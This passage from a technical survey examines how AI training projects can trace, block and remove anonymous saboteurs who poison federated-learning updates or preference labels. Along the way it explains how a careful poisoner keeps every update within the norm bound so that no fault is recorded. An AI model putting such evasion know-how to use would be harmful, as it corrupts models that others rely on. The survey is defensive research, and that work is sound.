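and find the name after a single fault. VeilFL therefore publishes no such value. This is the kind of key that Slamanig and colleagues deliberately give their linker, so a developer who added their linking method to VeilFL could accidentally remove the barrier between handle and name.

However, the mathematics doesn't enforce the threshold $q$. The calculation of $U^\kappa$ works as well after one fault as after five, so clients depend on honest committee members to refuse early requests.

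#### What the handle can't do

A client's accepted updates stay unlinkable even after its handle $U = g^u$ is public, because matching $U$ to a pseudonym $N = \hat g^u$ from another round is as hard as matching $U$ to $J$. This protects a client that made one mistake, but it also prevents an investigator from using the handle to find the client's other updates. The tracing committee could open all the earlier tracing pairs if somebody had kept them, but its rules allow it to open only confirmed faults.

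The handle also doesn't keep a client out of later rounds. A client with $q-1$ linked faults can join the next round under a new pseudonym, and the servers won't recognise it. The consortium can act against the client only once it knows the client's name.

The fault history lasts as long as the policy, which fixes the committees, their keys and the threshold. If the consortium replaces a committee or changes $q$, everyone starts again with no faults.

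#### Costs

Mishra and colleagues measured a prototype on a single computer. The table gives the median times. The opening times are for a committee of nine, five of whom must take part.

| Operation or data | Cost |
|---|---|
| Creating a submission | 2.11 ms |
| Verifying a submission | 3.01 ms, or 1.86 ms each in batches of 1,000 |
| Public part of a submission | 608 bytes |
| All extra data for the two servers | 1,248 bytes |
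| Recovering the handle | 3.97 ms |
| Recovering the directory key | 4.27 ms |

These figures cover only what VeilFL adds to PINE. They exclude the length check, training, storage and sending data over a network. The updates in the test had only 1,000 numbers. The proof about the certificate doesn't grow with the model, but hashing the private messages takes longer for larger updates. The results show that anonymity and two-stage opening add little overhead, but they don't measure the total resources needed for a complete round.

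### WhiteCloak bars a client without naming it

*WhiteCloak*, a system Lu, Cui and Lu presented in February 2026, instead keeps repeat offenders out of future rounds without ever opening an identity. It extends ACORN, a form of secure aggregation in which a single server collects masked updates and clients prove that their updates stay within set limits.

Each client has a registered ID $i$. In every round, it picks a random number $\xi$ and calculates a new credential

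$$c = F(i, \xi),$$

where $F$ is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know $i$. The client reveals $c$ and $\xi$ but not $i$. If it breaks the rules, the server puts the pair $(c,\xi)$ on a public blocklist.

To join a later round, every client must prove in zero knowledge that $F(i,\xi) \neq c$ for each pair $(\xi, c)$ on the list. Suppose client 2 broke the rules in round 8. In round 9, client 1 combines its own ID with the listed $\xi$ and can prove that the result differs from the listed credential. Client 2 gets the listed credential, so it can't produce the proof, even though it has a new credential for round 9. A further proof ties the new credential to a registered ID, so client 2 can't invent an ID to get past the list.

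WhiteCloak keeps $q$ blocklists, one for each number of offences, and bars only clients on the last list. To find the right list for an offender, the server asks for proofs that the client is not on the earlier ones. It then learns how many offences the client has already committed and that one of the entries on a particular list belongs to that client. If that list has only one entry, the server has linked two offences to the same client.

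Bans can also expire after a fixed time. A client who thinks the server made a mistake can appeal by resubmitting their original proof for the server to recheck.

WhiteCloak's anonymity depends more on the issuer than VeilFL's does. The issuer records every ID and each $\xi$ is public, so an issuer working with the server could calculate $F(i,\xi)$ for all registered IDs and see whose result matches. Lu and colleagues promise anonymity only towards the server and other clients. In VeilFL, the issuer sees $u$ only in hidden form and can't recognise a client's submissions this way.

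#### Two different figures for the added data

Lu and colleagues report in their abstract that WhiteCloak adds 1.77 seconds and 35.68 kilobytes per client to a round of ACORN, but in their introduction they give 1.42 seconds and 0.03 kilobytes. Both sets of figures are for 500 clients, with 25 offenders on the last blocklist.

The times differ because the longer one comes from a test with a language model of 818,000 parameters trained on Shakespeare, and the shorter one from a test with a 19,000-parameter model that recognises handwritten digits. The amount of data should be the same in both, because a breakdown lists 34.9 kilobytes for the blocklist proofs and 0.78 kilobytes for removing an offender's update, whatever the model, for a total of 35.68 kilobytes.

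The figure of 0.03 kilobytes should almost certainly be 0.03 megabytes. In the digit test, the total data per client rose from 5.68 to 5.71 megabytes, or by about 30 kilobytes, which agrees with 35.68 kilobytes after rounding.

Either way, the added time is small compared with ACORN itself, which took almost nine minutes per round in the Shakespeare test. But it is much longer than VeilFL's and grows over time, because a client's proofs take longer when the server bars more clients in a round and when there are more blocklists from earlier rounds to combine. VeilFL's proofs take the same time however many faults are on record.

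WhiteCloak spends some of its extra time repairing the sum of client updates. If the server only dropped an offender's update, the other clients' masks would no longer cancel, so honest clients have to help rebuild the offender's masks. VeilFL's servers hold separate shares for each client, so they can leave out a rejected update without help from clients.

### FedGT locates malicious clients by testing groups

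FedGT evaluates clients by the effect of their updates instead of the updates' length, but it doesn't hide who takes part. It is based on group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, so that one negative result clears everyone in the group.

The server assigns clients to overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation to learn the sum for each group. It tests each sum on a small validation dataset, then treats the groups whose sums perform best as clean and the rest as suspicious.

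In an example with five clients, the first group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and the second contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group looks suspicious, the server clears clients 2, 3 and 5, and the culprit is 1 or 4. If both groups look suspicious, client 2 may be responsible for both results, or each group may contain a different malicious client. Real designs use more groups, and the server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, allowing for errors in the tests. But if every group contains a malicious client, the server can't clear anyone, and the method flags all the clients.

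The server can also learn more from overlapping groups than it could from each group alone. If one group contains A, B and C and another contains B and C, the server can subtract the second sum from the first to get A's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation with $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose updates remain in any combination of the group sums. In the example with five clients, $r$ is 3. To locate saboteurs precisely, the server needs more informative groups, so it has to choose them carefully to keep $r$ large.

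The experiments used image datasets and a small number of clients, such as 15, some of whom had poisoned their own data. FedGT removed most of the malicious clients and did better than a method that limits the influence of outliers without identifying anyone. In the 2025 journal version, Xhemrishi and colleagues report that FedGT also did better than Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the others.

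After the test, FedGT excludes the flagged clients for the rest of the training, so the server must be able to recognise them in later rounds. VeilFL's pseudonyms last one round, which would be long enough to form the groups. Its servers could calculate each group's sum without further help from the clients, by adding up that group's shares. But the servers would need the tracing committee to link clients flagged in different rounds, and clients would lose some of the privacy that a single large sum provides.

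### Breaking the rules is not the same as doing harm

The systems differ in what can count against a client.

| System | Anonymous clients | What counts against a client | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoFel | Yes | Nothing during training | None |
| VeilFL | Yes, up to $q$ linked faults | An update that is too long, or two in one round | Linked faults, then a name |
| WhiteCloak | Yes | An update outside the limits, or a wrong masking key | A ban after $q$ offences |
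| FedGT | No | Poor results from the client's groups | Removal from training |

VeilFL and WhiteCloak punish violations that the servers can detect during the round. Neither reacts to an update that follows the rules but harms the model. Mishra and colleagues explicitly do not defend against harmful updates within the length bound. Lu and colleagues likewise define a malicious client as one who breaks the limits or uses a wrong key.

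A length bound limits how far a client can push the model in one round, but not in which direction. Suppose the server averages updates from 100 clients and allows a maximum length of 1. Without the bound, one saboteur could move the model by one unit in a single round by sending an update of length 100. The bound reduces this to 0.01 per round. If the honest updates neither help nor oppose the attack, the saboteur can still move the model by one unit in 100 rounds, or in five rounds with the help of 19 others. The attack takes more rounds or more accounts, but every update passes the check, so no client gets a fault.

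Lu and colleagues are more optimistic. Citing work on RoFL, an earlier system that checks masked updates, they write that such checks neutralise attacks over one or many rounds. That may hold for attacks that need unusually large updates, but it seems unlikely to hold in general, because a client who trains normally on poisoned data need not exceed the bound on update size. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this kind of poisoning the most realistic attack when a moderate number of organisations train a model together.

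As a result, a hospital with badly configured software may incur $q$ faults and lose its anonymity, while a careful saboteur incurs none.

VeilFL's cryptography could handle a different kind of fault if the log accepted the result of an investigation as a third type of record. The tracing committee would then open the corresponding tracing pair in the usual way. But by the time anyone notices the harm, the servers have usually added the update to a sum, and no one can examine it any more.

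### What keeping the updates would cost in privacy

To investigate later failures, the servers would have to keep individual updates in some form. They can't keep only the malicious updates, because they don't yet know which clients are malicious. In most tests of FLForensics, 80 of the 100 clients were honest, so four-fifths of the stored updates would come from honest clients.

Storing the updates in readable form would give up secure aggregation completely. Anyone with access to the archive could spend years trying to reconstruct the clients' data, using better methods than existed when the clients agreed to take part.

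Storing the shares separately is safer. The score in FLForensics multiplies an update by a gradient that both servers can know, and this works on shares too:

$$\nabla\ell\cdot x = \nabla\ell\cdot x_0 + \nabla\ell\cdot x_1$$

Each server takes the dot product of the gradient and its own share of the update, and the servers add their results. For example, if the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the update is $(2,1)$, the score is 10. Modulo 101, the shares of the update could be $(50,60)$ and $(53,42)$. One server gets 87 and the other gets 24, which add up to 111, or 10 modulo 101. The servers learn one number per update and never reconstruct the update itself.

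However, each score reveals something about the client's private data, and whoever chooses the gradient controls what it reveals. An investigator could calculate the gradient from a particular patient's medical record instead of from a failure. An unusual score would then suggest that the hospital had trained on that record. By submitting as many different gradients as the update has numbers, the investigator could reconstruct the whole update. The servers would therefore have to check that each request concerns a real failure and limit the number of requests.

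Keeping the shares after a round adds another risk. If the servers keep them for a year, an attacker who then breaks into both can combine the shares and read every update. Deleting the shares after each round prevents this. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest discarding AnoFel's encrypted updates after each round, mainly to save storage, since a single round with 512 clients sending 124 megabytes each takes up about 63 gigabytes. Deleting the updates also protects the clients, because enough members of AnoFel's committee could together decrypt any update that still exists.

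Anonymity would make the stored updates less useful, because FLForensics adds up each client's scores over many rounds. With VeilFL's pseudonyms, the servers could only score updates one at a time and ask the tracing committee to identify the clients behind the highest-scoring ones. This could miss a client that does a little harm in every round.

The servers could also keep only the sums of small groups. Suppose they randomly divide 100 clients into groups of ten in each round, and store the ten sums with the clients' tracing pairs. After a failure, they score the sums. If there is one saboteur and that client's group has the highest score, the tracing committee opens the group's ten pairs. An honest client has a one in 11 chance of being in the saboteur's group in each round. Across three of these rounds, the saboteur's handle appears three times, and the chance that any honest client's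 does too is about 7%.

No one would ever see a combined update from fewer than ten clients. But the committee would also open the tracing pairs of up to 27 honest clients and link those clients to any past or future faults. If there were several saboteurs in different groups, the committee would need more rounds and expose more honest clients.

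## Blocking, scoring and removing data without a name

Once a trainer has linked 200 labels to one anonymous saboteur, it can remove them from the training data, refuse the saboteur's future work or withhold pay. Removing the labels is the most direct option because the trainer already has them. Refusing future work is harder because, with unlinkable signatures, the trainer can't distinguish a banned labeller's next label from anyone else's. Anonymous blocklisting schemes address this by requiring every labeller to prove they are not banned.

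### Proving that none of the listed labels is yours

BLAC is an early scheme of this kind. Each labeller has a secret $u$ with a certificate from the issuer. For every label, the software picks a random number $n$ and attaches the tag $H(n)^u$, with a proof that it calculated the tag correctly. To ban a label's author, the trainer puts $n$ and the tag on a public list. At the next login, each labeller must prove in zero knowledge that, for every entry on the list, $H(n)^u$ computed with their own $u$ differs from the listed tag. WhiteCloak's blocklists for federated clients work similarly.

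In the small group modulo 23, suppose a saboteur's secret is 4 and the listed number hashes to 3, so the listed tag is $3^4 = 12$. Ruth's secret is 5, so she gets $3^5 = 13$ and can prove that her result isn't 12 without revealing it. The saboteur gets 12 again, so he can't produce the proof. This check doesn't require anyone to open or link signatures.

According to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (Rosenberg, 2024), a BLAC proof needs 144 bytes for each entry on the list, so a list of four million bans requires a proof of 549 mebibytes, which takes about 90 seconds to upload on a fast home connection. If a trainer lists all 1,000 poisoned labels, each login would require a proof of only about 144 kilobytes. If the trainer first links the labels that came from the same saboteur, it can list one label per saboteur, which shrinks the proof to about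 two kilobytes.

PEREA, by the same researchers, shortens the proof by covering only each user's latest $K$ actions. The trainer then has to catch a bad label before its author submits $K$ more. Chow, Ma and Yuen point out in *Scored Anonymous Credentials* that this encourages offenders to stay active until the proof no longer covers their bad records. A labeller who does 40 comparisons a day reaches 2,600 in three months of working days, so an investigation that takes this long would need a $K$ of at least 2,600. Everyone uses the same $K$, so a person who has labelled ten items would have to compute as much as the busiest labeller.

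Some of PEREA's successors also require the service to judge actions in order, so one undecided case can stop everybody from logging in. In Chow and colleagues' scheme, the service can judge actions in any order and lower a provisional score until it declares the score final. Only a user with $K$ unjudged actions has to wait. However, a trainer may not know for months whether a label is harmful, so honest labellers would soon reach this limit unless the trainer finalised most scores early.

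SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg developed with two colleagues, checks the whole list but reuses most of the work. It divides the list into chunks. A labeller's computer produces a proof for each chunk once, stores it, and combines the stored proofs into a short new one at each login. The combined proof looks different every time, so it doesn't identify the labeller. It is 130 kibibytes for a list of four million bans. Rosenberg estimates that a rented server costing around $10 a day could check at least 35 logins per second with a list of about 17 million.

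If the trainer lifts a mistaken ban, every SNARKBlock user has to redo the proof for the affected chunk. ALPACA, a later scheme, has proofs of constant size, but its list can only grow. *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ALPACA lifts a ban by issuing a signature that lets the user skip the old entry, which stays on record. The ShadowBlock scheme can delete entries. New bans also take computing time. *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.39 seconds per new ban for ALPACA and about 18 seconds per chunk of up to 1,024 changes for SNARKBlock. The paper's alternative avoids this work but gives each user a fixed pseudonym within a group, so a labelling project would again have a "labeller 417".

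These improvements matter most to large forums. With 1,000 labellers and ten bans, BLAC is small enough.

### A record that the labeller keeps and the trainer can change

Trainers may want something milder than a ban, such as a strike for each bad label and exclusion after $q$ strikes. But the strike comes long after the labeller has logged out, and the labeller has an incentive to avoid receiving it. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) solves this with callbacks. With each contribution, the labeller gives the trainer a ticket that the trainer can use later to change the labeller's private record.

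Ruth's record contains her number of strikes, a list of open tickets, the time of her last complete check and a random serial number. It exists in readable form only on her computer. A public bulletin board stores only a commitment to it, as in AVeCQ. The system then works as follows:

1. When Ruth submits a label, her software creates a new ticket, adds it to the record and posts a commitment to the new version. She sends the ticket to the trainer with the label.
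2. She reveals the old version's serial number and proves in zero knowledge that the old version is on the board, that the new one follows from it by the rules, and that she has fewer than $q$ strikes. The board refuses serial numbers it has seen before, so she can't go back to a version with fewer strikes.
3. If the trainer later finds the label harmful, it posts the ticket with an encrypted instruction to add a strike.
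4. Ruth's software regularly looks up each open ticket on the board. If the trainer has posted an instruction, the software has to carry it out and prove that it did so correctly. If there is none, it proves that too.
5. At her next login, Ruth has to prove that she completed such a check recently, for example within the last 24 hours.

Step 5 makes the strike unavoidable. Ruth can ignore the board for as long as she likes, but she can't submit another label until she has caught up with it. She can still submit a label before getting a verdict on the previous one, which AVeCQ doesn't allow.

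The ticket has to prevent two kinds of cheating. The first is Ruth posting instructions to herself, such as one that removes a strike. To prevent this, her software derives the ticket from the trainer's public key $P = g^x$. It picks a random $r$, uses $P^r$ as the ticket and sends $r$ to the trainer. The ticket is then also a public key, and its secret key is $rx$. The board accepts an instruction only if it is signed with this secret key, which only the trainer can compute because only the trainer knows $x$. In the small group with $g = 2$, a trainer with $x = 3$ has the public key 8. For $r = 2$, the ticket is $8^2 = 18$, and the trainer signs with the secret key 6, because $2^6$ is also 18.

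The trainer could post a garbled instruction that nobody can carry out, which would leave Ruth unable to complete her check. The rules let her software skip an instruction that doesn't decrypt properly. A dishonest trainer might also give Ruth a version of the board that no one else has, and recognise her when her proofs use it. Shih and colleagues suggest that users compare hashes of their boards to detect this.

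The record can follow any rule that can be written as a program, so strikes could be counted separately for each subject or lapse after a period of good work. The trainer can enforce a fault threshold without a linker, and without learning how many strikes a labeller has or which labels they came from. But it can't find the saboteur's other labels this way, so it would still need linkable signatures to remove them.

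#### Timings

Shih and colleagues measured a prototype on a desktop computer with eight cores. The times depend on how many callbacks the board can hold.

| Operation | Board for about 260,000 callbacks | Board for about 4 billion callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the user may contribute | 0.33 s | 0.37 s |
| Checking one ticket | 0.56 s | 0.64 s |
| Both in one proof | 0.74 s | 0.83 s |
| Verification by the server | 2.8 ms | 2.8 ms |

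Checking tickets in batches is faster, at roughly a quarter to a third of a second for each additional ticket. With other overhead included, the server handled 268 requests per second, so it could accept all 200,000 labels in the running example in about 12 minutes. Ruth's computer would take just over a minute to do the proofs for her 200 labels, and could do them while she reads.

### A label found bad three months later

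Suppose a labeller submits a poisoned comparison in March, and the trainer traces a harmful response to it in June. A strike against the labeller counts only if the ticket hasn't expired. Tickets need an expiry date because users would otherwise have to check every ticket they had ever issued. Shih and colleagues suggest 24 hours for Wikipedia, where editors who reject an edit undo it within five hours 90% of the time. Under that limit, the trainer could still post the March ticket in June, but the labeller's software would be allowed to ignore it.

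The trainer could instead set the expiry to 100 days, and the strike would then take effect the next time the saboteur logs in. Each complete check would take about a minute for someone who did only 200 comparisons. Someone who has labelled 40 items a day since March would have about 2,600 open tickets, and each check would take 10 to 15 minutes, which is tolerable overnight but not before every session.

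Using one ticket for each day's work would reduce the 2,600 tickets to about 65 and the check to around 20 seconds, but the trainer would see which 40 labels share a ticket. This is a reasonable tradeoff for most projects, since a daily pseudonym reveals the same links.

A longer expiry also creates a privacy risk that faster computers won't remove. The list of open tickets on Ruth's computer identifies every label she has submitted since March, so anyone who hacks the computer or subpoenas its contents can match the tickets to her labels. A thief would find up to 100 days of work under a 100-day expiry, compared with one day under a 24-hour expiry. Shih and colleagues think this risk is inherent in the approach, because a person can't answer for past actions that their own computer has no record of. They warn that it may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses. A labeller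 whose employer installs monitoring software on the same computer has little protection.

### Revoking members at scale

A system with an opener can exclude people without making everyone else prove that they haven't been revoked. The trainer sends the bad label to the opener, who identifies the member and returns a revocation token that the trainer uses to recognise and reject that member's future signatures. In most schemes of this type, the trainer has to test each signature against every token, which takes one computationally heavy operation per revoked member.

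*Provably Secure Anonymous-yet-Accountable Crowdsensing with Scalable Sublinear Revocation* (Rahaman, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) presents a faster way to check for revoked members in projects where volunteers collect data with their phones. Each signature contains a pseudonym that changes every period, such as every day. The server sorts the revoked pseudonyms for the current period and uses binary search to check whether the new signature's pseudonym is among them. With 70,000 revoked members, this takes about 17 comparisons.

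In their tests, the server took about 150 milliseconds on average to verify a signature, including the check against 70,000 revoked members. Signing took 1.69 seconds on a tablet of the time, after some preparation. The revocation token consists of two numbers, however many periods remain.

When a member is revoked in this scheme, the token reveals their pseudonyms for the remaining periods, but their earlier signatures from different days stay unlinkable. This is useful when a volunteer has only lost a phone. It is a drawback for a trainer with a poisoned dataset, who can use the token to block a saboteur in June but not to find the labels they submitted in March. A tracing trapdoor, like the one in traceable signatures, makes it possible to find those labels but exposes the member's entire history.

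The scheme also gives up some privacy from the start, because all of a member's signatures from one day can be linked. The group manager learns a member's name whenever it revokes them, though the server never does.

Slamanig and colleagues avoid naming the member by giving the revocation check to an online authority with a linking key. The authority calculates the signature's handle and looks it up in a table of revoked handles. The check takes equally long however many members have been revoked, and signers never have to download updates. But the authority sees a handle for every signature it checks, and Rahaman and colleagues object that such central checks could encourage mass surveillance. Splitting the linking key among several authorities reduces that danger. A trainer that receives labels weekly could have them checked once a week, so the authority wouldn't need to be online all the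 time.

Unlike these designs, zk-promises needs neither an opener nor a linker, and its server takes about three milliseconds per proof regardless of how many people are banned. Contributors' own devices do most of the work, which suits paid labellers at a desk better than volunteers with cheap phones.

Every form of exclusion also depends on the issuer. Someone who loses a computer loses the secret $u$ with it, and a new secret comes with a clean record. The issuer knows that this person had a credential but not whether it was in good standing, so a banned labeller could claim to have lost theirs. Limiting the number of replacements and starting every new credential with a low score would both help. Chow and colleagues note that a person who registers again then loses the reputation they had earned.

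### Removing the linked labels and retraining

These penalties don't repair the model, so the trainer also has to remove the saboteurs' labels and undo what the model learned from them.

If the trainer has linked all the labels from the ten saboteurs, it can drop all 2,000. Half of them are honest, but they make up only 0.5% of the dataset, and separating them from the rest would cost more than they are worth. Removal also requires less certainty than a ban, because a labeller who has already been paid loses nothing when the trainer discards their work, and needn't know about it.

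The trainer still can't discard labels too freely. In the earlier example of weak poison, about 140 honest labellers and six saboteurs each had four or more flagged labels. Dropping all of their labels would remove almost 15% of the dataset and still leave in the labels of four other saboteurs. If the honest labellers were flagged because they share an unusual opinion, that opinion would also be removed from the model's training data.

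The reliable way to undo the effect is to retrain without the labels. Preference labels are used late in training, so the original training on huge amounts of text doesn't have to be repeated. The trainer goes back to the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, fits a new reward model on the remaining 198,000 comparisons and repeats the reinforcement learning. If the model was trained with direct preference optimisation instead, the trainer repeats only that stage.

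Removing all the suspects' labels at once is best, because the failure can persist while another saboteur's copies of the same poison remain. But an incomplete removal can still help, as it did in the FLForensics test that missed two attackers.

#### Preparing for removal in advance

A trainer that expects frequent removals can divide the dataset into, say, 20 parts, train a separate reward model on each and average their scores. If all of a labeller's work is in one part, removing it means retraining one small model instead of 20.

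This arrangement doesn't work with unlinkable labels, because the trainer can't tell which labels came from the same person and belong in the same part. A saboteur's 200 labels would be scattered, about ten in each part, and the trainer would have to retrain all 20 models. The issuer could solve this by writing a part number into each certificate and having labellers prove that number with every label, but that would narrow each label's possible sources from 1,000 people to 50.

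#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. One method uses the same mathematics as influence functions. If training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ labels, then removing a set $B$ of labels should move the parameters to about

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in B}\nabla\ell(\theta;z).$$

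Here $H$ again contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The sum represents the effect of the labels in $B$ on training, and the formula reverses it.

The estimate is accurate only when $B$ is small. For the simplest model, a single number that training sets to the average of the data, the formula makes 99% of the right correction when the trainer removes 1% of the data, and 90% when it removes 10%. The estimate is far less reliable for a language model, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and $H$ is too large to calculate exactly.

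The tests by Rose and colleagues give some indirect evidence. For two of the attacks, their unlearning score usually identified a single malicious owner, so unlearning that owner's data must have had a noticeable effect on the failure. But the tests were designed to find attackers, mostly used small models, and don't establish that an unlearned model is as clean as a retrained one.

A trainer could reasonably use unlearning as a stopgap until the next full training run. The trainer should then test the model on new prompts as well as the one that revealed the problem, because unlearning can suppress one bad answer without removing the tendency that produced it.

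### Why a client is hard to subtract from a federated model

In federated learning with secure aggregation, the server has only the sum of the updates, so it can't isolate the saboteur's update and subtract it. It could request the original update from the saboteur, but would probably get no answer or a false one.

Even with the original updates, subtraction would give the wrong result. Suppose a model consists of one number that starts at 0. Two honest clients have a target of 0, and a saboteur has a target of 18. In each round, every client sends half the difference between its target and the model's current value, and the server adds the average to the model.

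| Round | Model before | Honest updates | Saboteur's update | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.5 and −1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The saboteur's two updates contributed $(9 + 7.5)/3 = 5.5$. Subtracting this from 4.5 gives −1, but without the saboteur the model would have stayed at 0. The honest clients' updates in round 2 had partly offset the saboteur's first update, and the subtraction leaves that correction in the model after removing what it corrected. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of rounds.

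The thorough solution is to restore a copy of the model from before the saboteur joined and repeat the later rounds without them. Honest clients must then train again, and some may have left or deleted their data. This method also requires knowing when the saboteur first took part, which the server can't determine if clients are anonymous and their updates unlinkable. Running a few more rounds with only honest clients takes less work and may reduce the damage, but it doesn't guarantee that a hidden trigger is gone.

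### Withholding pay

Trainers can withhold payment from someone whose name they don't know only if they haven't paid yet, so they need a delay between the work and the payment, and a way to pay anonymous people.

In the system by Rahaman and colleagues, the server gives the participant a signed receipt for each submission. The participant can hand the receipts to the group manager, who knows everyone's identity and distributes the rewards. But if the server and the manager compare their records, they can use the receipts to link each submission to a person. The server could sign receipts blindly, without seeing what it signs, but then it couldn't cancel the receipt for a label that turns out to be poisoned.

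A private record like the one in zk-promises could resolve this conflict. Ruth's record would hold a balance as well as her strikes. Each label would add to the balance, and she could withdraw the money for a label once its ticket had expired. If the trainer posted the ticket before then, the instruction would deduct the amount. She would have to withdraw standard sums, because an unusual sum could show how much work she had done.

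Few labellers can wait 100 days for their wages, so a trainer might hold back only a tenth of the pay. Someone who labels 40 items a day would then risk losing the pay for about 260 labels, or six and a half days' work. That is enough to discourage carelessness, but it would hardly deter a saboteur paid to damage the model. Honest labellers would also lose money whenever the trainer made a mistake.

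### The contributor who never comes back

Blocklists, strikes and revocation all take effect at the next login, so they don't affect a saboteur who poisons 100 labels in one week and leaves. The saboteur never has to prove anything again, and if the trainer posts a callback, no software will ever fetch it.

The trainer can keep any pay it has held back, but only removing the poisoned labels repairs the damage, and removal works just as well after the contributor has left. Since the saboteur won't help, the trainer needs a way to link the labels without the signer's cooperation, such as a linking authority or batch conversion. A system built only on callbacks would leave the other 99 poisoned labels in the dataset.

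Shih and colleagues' scheme does let the board stop a saboteur from waiting for all the tickets to expire and resuming with a clean record after two years. The board can discard records that their owners haven't updated for a year, and those owners are then locked out. An honest labeller who takes a long break is also locked out and has to ask the issuer for a new credential.

### Consequences that need a name

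Some consequences require identifying the saboteur. A court can't enforce a judgment against a handle, so a trainer that wants damages has to find out who the saboteur is. Criminal prosecution also requires a name. The trainer can take a deposit without one, but can't recover money that the saboteur has already withdrawn and spent.

An employer can bar a credential from a project without knowing the holder's name, but needs the name to dismiss that person from their job. A vendor also needs a name to warn other vendors about someone, unless they all accept the same credentials and share a blocklist.

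Names also matter when the trainer wants to know why someone mislabelled data. A linked bundle can show that 100 mislabelled comparisons about medicine came from one account, but not whether its owner acted alone, was paid by a competitor, or had rented the account to a stranger.

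## Who may link or open, and the risk of false accusation

Whoever holds the opener's key can find the author of any label in the dataset at any time. Decrypting a signature takes the same short calculation whether the label is poisoned or honest, and requires no evidence of harm. A promise to open signatures only after finding misuse is therefore usually a rule that the keyholders must choose to follow, because the cryptography doesn't enforce it. The same is true of linking keys. VeilFL's fault threshold is also such a rule, and Mishra and colleagues' threat model excludes committees with enough corrupt members to break it.

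### Splitting the key among a committee

A trainer can make the rule harder to break by splitting the key so nobody can use it alone. The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a polynomial. If any two of three committee members should be able to open signatures, the polynomial is a straight line.

In the small group modulo 23, the opener's key is $z=3$, and exponents are taken modulo 11. The line $f(x)=3+5x$ has the key as its value at 0, and the three members receive the shares $f(1)=8$, $f(2)=2$ and $f(3)=7$. A member with one share learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at 0. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, the first two give $2f(1)-f(2)=14=3$.

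The members can open Ruth's signature without showing anyone their shares. The signature contains $C_1=16$. One member publishes $16^8=12$, another publishes $16^2=3$, and anyone can combine the results:

$$\frac{12^2}{3} = \frac{144}{3} = 48 = 2$$

This is the value of $C_1^z$ that the single opener calculated, and $18/2=9$ is again Ruth's $Y$. In VeilFL, each member also proves that they used their real share. The proof is tied to the fault under investigation, so nobody can reuse it for another request.

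With nine members and a threshold of five, five have to collude to open a signature wrongly. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of taking a bribe or losing their share to a hacker. A single opener would carry that same 10% risk, but the chance of five or more of the nine being compromised would be less than 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the members are compromised independently, which is unlikely if the trainer appoints and pays all of them. Five members who refuse or disappear can also block a justified opening.

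If five members do collude, nobody else will notice. They can copy a signature from the dataset and do the calculation in private.

### Separate keys and proofs of correct answers

Giving the linking key and the opening key to different parties limits what each can do alone. A corrupt linker can group everyone's labels but needs the vendor's register to identify who made them. In VeilFL, the two committees must have no members in common. Naming a client with no confirmed faults requires a corrupt quorum in both committees and the help of the issuer, who keeps the directory. But once the tracing committee has properly opened a client's first fault, that client's handle is in the public log. A corrupt quorum in the identification committee can then name the client with the issuer's help, even if the client never reaches the threshold.

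A key holder could also give false answers, but proofs can prevent this. An opener who has to prove each opening can't blame Samuel for Ruth's label. Blazy and colleagues define a similar property for linkers, called linking soundness, under which even a corrupt linker working with dishonest members can't produce a false linking proof. But these proofs don't stop a key holder from secretly learning the truth, since an opener who opens Ruth's label out of curiosity has no reason to produce a proof.

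### A token for each message

*Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019, the full version of work first presented in 2012) divides the opener's power in another way. It adds an admitter, who can't identify anyone but decides which messages the opener may open. To find the signer, the opener needs both its own key and a token the admitter computes for that exact message. The scheme relies on identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key, and uses the signed message as that text.

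The opener can use one token to open every signature on the same message, without involving the admitter each time. Emura and colleagues give the example of a car park where drivers sign the date as they enter. If someone is murdered there, the admitter issues one token for that date and the opener identifies everyone who drove in that day.

Most of those drivers would be innocent, and the same could happen with labels. If ten labellers judge the same comparison and sign only the comparison and their choice, a token for one wrong answer would let the opener identify everyone who gave it. If each record contains its own serial number, a token opens exactly one label. But to find a saboteur's other labels by opening signatures, the opener would then need a token for each of the remaining 199,999, so the trainer would need a separate way to link the saboteur's labels.

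The opener and the admitter have to collude to open signatures without justification, although an admitter who approves every request does as much damage as one who colludes. The security proofs also assume an honest setup, including the generation of members' signing keys. *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) shows how an admitter can prove that it generated its tokens correctly. This doesn't prove that the admitter had good grounds for issuing them, or that it hasn't privately given the opener others.

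Message-dependent opening can enforce the rule cryptographically. Once the period for investigations is over, the admitter can erase its secret key, so that the opener can open only messages for which it already has tokens. Labellers would have to trust that the admitter kept no copy of the key. The signatures are small enough for a large dataset. Each takes about 455 bytes in the more compact of Emura and colleagues' two schemes, but at a security level of 80 bits, well below the 128 bits usual today.

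### Requests that everyone can see

Brorsson, David and colleagues (2023), in *PAPR*, designed credentials whose issuer can identify a holder only by asking in public. The name stands for publicly auditable privacy revocation. Gentile (2023), in *Expanding Blockchain Horizons through Privacy-Preserving Computation*, sets out the protocol in full:

1. Ruth's software takes the list of all users' public keys, hides each key in a commitment, shuffles the commitments and publishes them with a proof that it shuffled them correctly.
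2. The issuer picks a committee from the shuffled list without knowing whose keys it has picked.
3. Ruth's software splits her identity into shares, encrypts one for each committee member and proves that it did so correctly.
4. To find out who holds a credential, the issuer has to post a signed request on a public bulletin board, because it doesn't know whom to ask.
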